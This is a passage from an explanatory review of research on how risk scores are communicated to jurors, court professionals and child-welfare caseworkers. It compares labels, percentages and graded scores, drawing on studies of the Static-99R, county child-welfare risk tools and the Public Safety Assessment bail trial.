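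To predict future offending, experts most often rely on the Static-99R or its predecessor. The Static-99R is much simpler than the AI models in the earlier experiments. An evaluator adds up points for ten facts, such as age and previous offences, and looks up how often men with the same total reoffended. According to *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, totals run from −3 to 12, and the tool ranks a man who reoffends above one who does not about two times in three.

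Krauss and colleagues based the testimony in their hearing on this tool. They stated each of four risk levels either as a verbal label or as a number. Because both formats had four levels, the experiment compares words with numbers and does not test coarsening.

Participants seemed to reduce the four labels to "low" and "high", since the labels did not produce four distinct responses. This made the labels work much like a yes-or-no signal. In the loan experiment, the researchers chose the cut-off, and the best one matched the specialists' action threshold. Here the jurors set the cut-off between low and high themselves, and a real court would not know where it was.

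The same division appeared in the level of risk participants required before they would commit someone. This is odd because that threshold should depend on how harmful each of the two errors would be, not on how risky the particular man is.

Verdicts might differ more between high-risk and low-risk offenders when jurors are given labels instead of numbers, for two reasons. First, most jurors don't know whether 15% is a high or a low rate for a sexual offender, but they can tell from the label. Second, "high risk" sounds like the legal test, "likely to reoffend", and so suggests a verdict. An expert could provide the comparison with other offenders without suggesting a verdict by giving the percentage and adding that only 4% of offenders score higher. If verdicts then differed as much as they do with labels, the missing comparison would be the better explanation.

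### The same score in three formats

An experiment by Jorge Varela and colleagues, published in 2014, had found a similar pattern in people's ratings of risk. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* reports that 211 people called for jury duty in an American city read a short tutorial on the Static-99R and a description of an offender. The offender's score was either 1 or 6, and the researchers expressed it in one of three ways.

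| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category | "Low" risk | "High" risk |
| Recidivism rate | 9.4% rearrested within five years | 31.2% rearrested within five years |
| Relative risk | three quarters of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical sex offender's rate |

People who read a risk category rated the high-scoring man as a significantly greater risk than the low-scoring man. Ratings barely differed among people who read recidivism rates, although one rate was more than three times the other, and differed only slightly among those who read relative risks. Most of the difference between the effects of categories and rates came from the high score. Ratings were about two thirds of a standard deviation higher for "High" than for "31.2%", but only slightly, and not significantly, lower for "Low" than for "9.4%".

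Almost all participants thought the man was dangerous, regardless of what they had read, and 95% said he would commit a new sexual offence within five years. In surveys, Americans estimate that about three quarters of sexual offenders will reoffend, but the rate in a large review of studies was 11.5%. Varela's team suggests that people with such a strong expectation notice evidence that supports it and discount evidence against it. Participants also considered the tool's results less important when the score was low.

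Relative risk is especially hard to use when people are wrong about the typical rate. Someone who believes that 74% of sexual offenders reoffend would calculate "three quarters of the typical rate" as about 56%, when the true figure is closer to 9%. The same arithmetic gives 215% for "2.91 times the typical rate", which is impossible. Many participants apparently did no arithmetic. Nearly 80% of those who read that the man's rate was three quarters of the typical one still said that he was more likely to reoffend than other offenders.

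A later experiment did not reproduce the advantage of labels. Lehmann, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, adapted Varela's design for 166 members of the general population and used updated figures for the tool. The offender's risk level affected people's ratings, but the format neither affected the ratings nor changed the effect of risk level. This makes the earlier result less certain, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since only about 28 people read each version if the participants were evenly spread over two scores and three formats.

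The recipients' characteristics mattered more. When Lehmann and colleagues added people's attitudes towards sex offenders, their authoritarianism and their enjoyment of hard thinking to the analysis, they could explain 34% of the variation in ratings, up from 9%. They recommend giving several formats together, since nobody in a real courtroom knows the biases of the people listening.

### How far estimates exceed the tool's figure

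Labels also seem to inflate estimates of violence in general. For *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019) recruited 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Each listened to a recording of a psychologist describing a defendant's result on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, another points-based tool. Some heard only that he was a "medium" risk, some heard only what treatment and supervision he needed, and others heard a percentage, with or without the other information.

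People who heard no percentage gave the highest estimates of future violence. Those who heard the category, the recommendations and the percentage together did not overestimate in the same way, so the overestimation seems to come from giving a label without a number. Adding a label to a number does no obvious harm. A person who hears only "medium" has to decide what percentage that means, and if they believe that most defendants like this one become violent again, they will choose a high one.

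The percentage helped jurors predict violence only over the seven- and ten-year periods for which the expert had given risks. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* reports that the formats no longer differed when jurors had to predict violence over some other period. Participants' choices about sentencing and release were also similar in all six groups. This is weak evidence that format is irrelevant to such decisions, because each group had only about 26 people and the crime was serious enough to outweigh other considerations.

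In a companion study, even people given numerical risk estimates thought the risk was much higher. Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, tested 103 former jurors. The expert estimated the risk at 17% over seven years and 31% over ten. Participants given numbers made the lowest estimates, but average estimates across the study ranged from about 40% to 62%. A second sample of 199 people, mostly students, also overestimated the risk, though slightly less.

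*‘He seems odd’* found that giving people a percentage and a risk label together nearly halved their average estimate of a man's risk of reoffending. The 427 online participants first estimated the risk for any convicted sexual offender at 66% on average. After reading about a particular man, they put his risk at about 48%. They then learned that his Static-99R score was 2, that this counted as "medium risk", and that 7.0% to 8.8% of men in that category reoffend within five years. Their average estimate fell to 25.6%.

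That average is still about three times the stated rate, but it describes the typical participant poorly. Most answers were low, but about a quarter of participants answered so far above the middle of the group that they would have counted as outliers under the researchers' own rule. Apparently, many people accepted the stated rate and a minority largely ignored it.

The tool's information also seemed to reduce bias from irrelevant details about the man. Half of the participants had read that he was a former bank manager who volunteered at a homeless shelter, and half that he was a janitor whose neighbour found him odd. Before participants saw the score, estimates were 14 points higher for the janitor. Afterwards the gap was about 5 points and no longer significant. Everyone received both the label and the percentage, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

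Some of the overestimation in these studies may be reasonable. Varela's participants read Static-99R figures for rearrests but were asked about new offences, and police do not solve every crime. The amount of overestimation also depends on the response scale. The forensic clinicians gave lower percentages when the scale had finer divisions at the low end. Neither point comes close to explaining why 95% of Varela's participants expected a new offence, when even the higher of the two scores implied only a 31.2% chance of rearrest.

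### When clearer verdicts are better verdicts

A juror who responds to risk is using the evidence, which seems better than ignoring it, but whether the resulting verdicts are right depends on how much risk justifies confinement. Suppose juries hear 200 cases, 100 of men with a 10% risk and 100 of men with a 30% risk. They commit 40 of the lower-risk men and 80 of the higher-risk men when given labels, but 50 from each group when given numbers. These figures are invented but follow the pattern Krauss and colleagues found. The table counts a verdict as wrong if it commits a man whose risk is below the threshold or doesn't commit one whose risk is above it.

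| Risk that justifies commitment | Who should be committed | Wrong verdicts with labels | Wrong verdicts with numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 5% | all 200 | 80 | 100 |
| Above 20% | the 100 higher-risk men | 60 | 100 |
| Above 50% | nobody | 120 | 100 |

Labels do much better if the threshold lies between the two risks. If it is 50%, they do worse, because the extra commitments are all mistakes. And a juror whose threshold is 5% or 50% has no reason to treat the two groups differently, so verdicts that do not vary with the number can be perfectly rational. (That defence does not cover Varela's participants, who were rating the man's risk and should have given a higher rating to a higher rate.)

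The legal thresholds are unclear. Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014) compared state civil commitment laws in *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* Iowa requires that the person be more likely than not to reoffend, while Minnesota's supreme court requires "highly likely". California's supreme court does not require a chance above 50% if the danger is serious and well founded, and the highest court in Massachusetts refuses to attach any number to "likely". Texas had no court decision at the time that explained what "likely" means.

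Knighton and colleagues then questioned 153 real jurors from 14 commitment trials in Texas after their verdicts. Of these jurors, 82% considered a 15% chance of reoffending "likely", and 54% considered even a 1% chance likely. If a juror would confine a man at a 1% risk, the formula for the action threshold implies that the juror considers failing to confine someone who reoffends 99 times as bad as confining someone who would not have. At 15%, it is nearly six times as bad. The researchers conclude that jurors were thinking more about the severity of the harm than its probability.

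However, jurors who had heard lower risk estimates at trial were also more likely to say that a very low chance was enough. They may have been justifying a verdict they had just given. Their thresholds seem to have moved with the evidence, as thresholds did in the simulated hearing, so it is very hard to say what a correct verdict would have been. Researchers could count right answers in the loan and fact-checking experiments, but in most of the courtroom experiments they can only compare people's estimates with the tool's figures and their verdicts with one another.

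Using a label also takes part of the decision away from the jury. In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, Scurich (2018) argues that whoever decides where "high risk" begins makes a value judgment about how bad each kind of error is, and that this judgment is the jury's job rather than a scientific question. Scurich adds that experts disagree on what level of risk counts as high, and that sorting a continuous estimate into categories does not improve its predictions.

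A jury could hear a different Static-99R risk label for a man whose record had not changed. In Varela's experiment, a score of 1 was "Low", following the developers' categories at the time. In the newer five-level system, the same score is "average risk".

Percentages have some of the same difficulty, because they depend on the comparison group. Varela's team took their 31.2% from a sample of unusually high-risk offenders. The rate for the same score was 14.7% in a routine sample, which the tool's workbook recommended for most evaluations. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* points out that readers also misunderstand rates, ratios and percentile ranks. Still, a lawyer can ask an expert which group a percentage comes from, while it is harder to cross-examine a witness about what "high" means when the profession has no agreed definition.

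Some judges object that percentages describe other people. In *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, Slobogin (2026) notes that courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have excluded testimony about group risk for not being individualized. Slobogin replies that nearly all expert knowledge about a person's future comes from studying others, and the objection would apply equally to a category based on the same data. Slobogin wants lawmakers to specify the required level of risk, the type of offence and the period. An expert would not have to claim that the level had been reached. The jury could compare the expert's percentage with the threshold in the statute, which the mock jurors had no means of doing.

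### Judges, lawyers and probation officers

Professionals might handle numbers better than jurors do. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues tested this in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (2016) with 200 court professionals from four counties, including 24 judges, 87 prosecutors and public defenders, and 73 probation officers. Participants read summaries of six real cases and estimated each offender's chance of arrest within three years. They then saw the offender's score from 0 to 14, based on eight facts such as age and previous arrests, and a table or bar graph showing the arrest rate for every score. After that, they revised their estimate and chose a sentence.

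| Case | Arrest rate for the score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Chose prison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 35% | 31% | 28% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 64% | 50% | 29% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 48% | 45% | 34% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 64% | 61% | 53% |
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 76% | 77% | 76% |

In the four cases with lower rates, the average estimate moved between 15% and 39% of the way towards the tool's figure, and it hardly changed in the other two. Participants left 55% of their estimates unchanged, and the averages stayed above the tool's rate in every case. Ruback and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the scale added nothing, since the case summaries already contained the facts behind it. The loan specialists were in the same position and also gave the model too little weight.

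The professionals chose prison more often as the tool's rate rose, and their choices followed the rate more closely than the verdicts of the mock jurors who received numbers. They thought the second drug offender was more likely to be arrested than the first, but fewer of them chose prison for him, in line with his lower rate. This pattern cannot be attributed to the percentages, because the offenders also differed in their records and crimes, and everyone saw the tool's output before choosing a sentence. But it does suggest that people given percentages can still treat higher and lower risks differently when they see several cases and the whole range of rates, which gives them something to compare a percentage with.

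How the score was displayed had little effect on participants' estimates. Including a full breakdown made no difference, and the choice between a table and a graph changed the estimates only for the two burglaries, in opposite directions. Participants nevertheless clearly preferred the full breakdown and, in their overall rankings, the graph. No group received a verbal category, so the study can't show whether professionals would have responded more to words.

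Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, found even less response to numbers. They sent written cases to 298 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial officers, who decided whether to release a defendant before trial. The stated risk of misconduct was 30%, 40%, 50% or a range of 30–50%, and the charge was either violent or nonviolent. For both kinds of charge, decisions did not differ significantly between participants given a single figure and those given the range.

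*Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, Rodriguez's account of the same project, reports that participants' written explanations often mentioned risk but seldom the actual figure. Some participants interpreted the percentage in their own way, and others set their own criteria for what made someone risky. Rodriguez also warns that the study may have been too small to detect small effects. With about 75 people shown each version of the risk, it could reliably detect only differences in release rates of roughly 20 percentage points or more. It could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points, which would matter a great deal to defendants.

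### "20 out of 100" or "20% likely"

Two numerical messages with the same meaning can also lead to different decisions. In research by Slovic and colleagues, forensic clinicians saw a patient as much more dangerous when his risk was given as a frequency. They were more likely to keep him in hospital if they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would be violent than if they read that he was 20% likely to be violent. The proposed explanation is again that frequencies are easier to picture.

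If frequencies make people more cautious by making violence easier to picture, vivid descriptions should do the same. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, varied both the number format and how vividly the text described the violence. Frequencies and vivid descriptions each led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

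Decisions can also depend on whether an expert states the probability of violence or of nonviolence. Ruback and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John in which people chose to commit a person described as "26 percent likely to be violent" more often than one described as 74% likely to be nonviolent.

More caution is not necessarily an error. The clinicians' decisions had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether "20%" made them too relaxed or "20 out of 100" made them too fearful. The road-salting experiment did have a correct answer. Frequencies also made students more cautious near the threshold, but when the forecasts were accurate, their decisions cost almost the same as decisions made with percentages.

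## Child welfare workers and judges using graded risk scores

Many public agencies show staff a graded risk score, such as a number from 1 to 20, before they make a yes-or-no decision. Field studies of these scores show how people use a graded scale at work, but they can't show which format is better because they don't compare percentages with yes-or-no predictions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. It is unclear whether this was a mistake, because a middling score may be a poor reason to change a decision.

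### A 20-point scale for a yes-or-no decision

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers review reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. The county's risk tool uses 460 facts, mostly from past child welfare and public benefits records, to predict whether a child will enter out-of-home care within two years. It does not use the new report. The screen shows a score from 1 to 20 and a chart of the predicted placement rate at each score. At the time of the study, the rate was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

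As part of a larger trial, the county randomly assigned some teams to see the score. Researchers filmed 52 meetings and could transcribe 41 of them, which covered 207 reports. Teams with the tool discussed the family's history and the new report and formed a view before looking at the score.

Workers talked about the score but never about the percentages. When one team was unsure about a complex case and saw that its score was 8, a member said, "It's like, eh?" Another worker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means", and a third called mid-range scores useless. A team could have used the chart to choose a placement rate above which to investigate, but the researchers saw no team do this.

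This evidence consists mainly of remarks in meetings. The researchers did not ask workers to estimate the risk before and after seeing the score, so a middling score could have changed a worker's view without anyone mentioning it.

### How workers explained disagreement

If a score matched the team's view, workers noted the fact and moved on. If it didn't, they usually looked for reasons why the tool was wrong:

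- They thought it relied too heavily on the past. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the family's earlier problems.
- They suspected that it gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. This was guesswork, since they did not know the weights.
- They pointed out that it lacked context, such as whether the family was already getting help.

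Some of these criticisms were sound. For example, a tool that ignores the new report cannot account for an injury that happened yesterday. But that weakness is just as serious when the score agrees with the team, and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed.

People who form a view first do not always resist a tool's prediction, as the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues showed. But the Douglas County teams had reached their view as a group and had information that the tool lacked.

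The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both cases, the team had decided against an investigation and then saw a high score, 16 in the first case and 20 in the second. In the second case, the team contacted colleagues who were already handling another report about the same child.

Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate (p = 0.72). They take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions, but it is weak evidence. The margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could have been three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Scores and decisions could also be unrelated because the decision depends mostly on the new report, which the score leaves out.

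### Two explanations for the neglected middle

Workers may be unable to use fine gradations. They had to make a yes-or-no decision from a 20-level score, with no rule for turning the score into a decision. A score of 1 or 20 suggests an action by itself, but a 12 is useful only to someone who knows what risk it represents and how much risk justifies an investigation.

Alternatively, a middling score may rightly have little effect because it describes an ordinary case. Eiermann and colleagues allow that workers may have overlooked the percentages, or that the percentages may have differed too little in the middle of the scale to matter.

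An invented example shows when ignoring the score would be reasonable. Suppose 8% of all reported children later enter care, and a team finds a new report more worrying than most and puts the child's risk at 15%. If the score is independent of what the team already knows, the team can use Bayes' rule to update its estimate, multiplying its odds by the odds for children with that score and dividing by the odds for all reported children.

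| Score | Placement rate at this score | Team's estimate after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4% | 8% |
| 13 | 8% | 15% |
| 20 | 35% | 52% |

A score of 13 represents average risk, so the team is right to ignore it. A score of 8 should roughly halve their estimate. If they investigate whenever the risk is above 10%, a score of 8 should also reverse their decision.

The scores rank children by risk, but risk does not rise in equal steps from one score to the next. In the real tool, children who scored 8 had a placement rate below 5%, less than a seventh of the rate at 20. Because 8 is near the middle of the scale, the worker who responded to it with "eh" may have mistaken a fairly low risk for a middling one.

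However, the correct adjustment is smaller than in the example because teams have already read much of the history behind the score, so ignoring a modest difference is easier to defend.

If workers treat the 20 levels as "low", "no help" and "high", a three-level display might work about as well, as it did for the fact-checkers. Mock jurors also seemed to reduce four risk labels to two. But an experiment that merged the middle scores would not show whether workers have a good reason to ignore them, because workers who ignore those scores would make the same decisions either way.

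### A score that helped although workers did not follow it

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in another Colorado county. The study randomized whether teams could see each family's scores, and covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The screen also showed each child's chance of removal from home, which was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Here too, workers seem to have discussed only the score. They wrote it down in at least 73% of cases, and about as often for middling scores as for high or low ones.

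When teams had the tool, an index of children's hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Their hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, but the second result was not statistically significant on its own at the usual level (p = 0.068).

Yet teams with the tool investigated almost the same share of children as teams without it, both overall and at every score. They did choose different children. With the tool, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when teams had the tool, though this difference is only marginally significant.

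A flat investigation rate therefore does not prove that a score is useless to the people who see it, and it can also be sensible. The score predicts how likely a child is to be removed, but a team needs to know how much an investigation would help. Suppose an investigation would lower one child's risk of serious harm from 40% to 38%, because the agency already knows the family, and another's from 12% to 6%. The second investigation would do more good, even though that child's risk is lower. Within the previous year, the agency in this county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another investigation may often have added little.

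In Grimon and Mills's study, the tool seemed to help most in the top fifth of scores. It also led workers to use more words about time, such as "new" and "prior", in their notes on children in the top three fifths, and to mention siblings and custody more often at all score levels. A middling score may therefore have influenced the discussion even when it did not favour either decision.

Low scores may also have affected decisions. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when teams had the tool. The smallest groups in this comparison had only about two dozen children.

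The trial compared a score with no score, so it can't show whether workers needed 20 levels. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number simply reminded teams to consider the family's history. If so, a much coarser score might have worked as well.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could ask each team to estimate the child's risk and make a provisional decision, then randomly choose whether to show the team the score. They could then compare children whom teams initially judged alike but who scored, say, 8 and 12. If the children who scored 12 later come to more harm but the teams treat both groups the same, the teams are missing useful information. If both groups fare equally well, the teams are right to ignore the difference.

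This comparison would need thousands of cases, because risk differs only moderately among children with mid-range scores. It would also have to account for the effect of an investigation, perhaps by comparing similar children whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient teams. Otherwise researchers might criticise workers for ignoring a risk that an investigation could not have reduced.

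A second experiment could show the same risk at different points on a scale. One group of workers might see a 5% placement risk as a score of "8 out of 20" and another as "5 out of 100". If the groups made different decisions, the difference would come from the number's position on the scale, not from the risk. The forensic clinicians who gave lower percentages when answering on a finer scale made a similar mistake.

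### Scores with labels or default actions

In two other trials, decisions also changed mainly at the high end of the scale. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a risk score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell. Eiermann and colleagues report that in the larger Douglas County trial, teams with the score investigated slightly more high-risk cases but handled low-risk ones as before.

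The opposite pattern appears in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan's (2026) study of a large county in the western United States. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 with a colour from green to red and one of five labels from "very low" to "very high". Because of a technical fault, only morning teams could see this display. The researchers report that it reduced investigations of low-risk children, did not affect higher-risk cases and had less influence over time. One of their analyses also found a reduction for "medium" cases, so a label may make a middling score easier to use.

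These results are shaky. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same, and the researchers had no records of which earlier meetings took place in the morning. Simple averages also show the opposite: teams investigated more low-risk children when they used the tool.

An agency can go further and attach an action to some of the scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the highest scores trigger a protocol that makes an investigation the default, although a supervisor can override it. Lower scores leave the decision open. This formalizes what the Douglas County workers seemed to do informally, except that the agency chooses which scores count as high.

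### Bail decisions with scores and a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial, provides both graded scores and a recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested it in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The tool uses age and criminal history to calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula then uses these and other considerations, such as the current charges, to produce one of four recommendations. The mildest is a signature bond, or release on a signed promise to return to court. The other three involve increasingly strict cash bail.

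If a case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Otherwise the judge decided without it. The table covers 1,891 people. Its last two rows split those released on a signature bond by whether they committed a new crime.

| Outcome | Without the printout | With the printout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
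| Smaller cash bail | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The printout hardly changed the overall pattern of decisions. The judge was harsher towards people with higher scores, whether or not the judge had seen the scores. Decisions varied little across the lower scores, but given that the overall pattern was similar without the printout, this does not show that the judge ignored small differences on it.

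Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to test whether the decisions improved. They count it as an error to release someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime, or to require cash bail from someone who would not have committed a crime if released. Nobody can observe the second error directly, because the person did not get a signature bond.

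Random assignment gets around this problem because both groups should have about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. If more of these people get a signature bond in one group, fewer of them face needless bail. In the table, successful releases rose by 0.7 points with the printout, so needless bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. Releases followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points. Total errors therefore fell by just under 2 points, but a rough 95% range runs from a decrease of 9 points to an increase of more than 5.

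Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore find no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a real harm, and Grimon and Mills point out that it involved only one judge. The results are also interim, covering the first year of cases in a 30-month trial. The final report, which Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, is a better guide to its overall effect.

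The judge did respond somewhat to the recommendation. When the researchers reduced it to a choice between a signature bond and cash bail, the judge's decisions differed from it in just over 30% of cases, and the printout increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points. But the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would have led to needless cash bail more often.

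Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime or a missed court date is bad enough compared with needless bail. A judge who weighs these harms differently would need the scores as well as the recommendation. The printout always included both, so the trial cannot show which the judge used.
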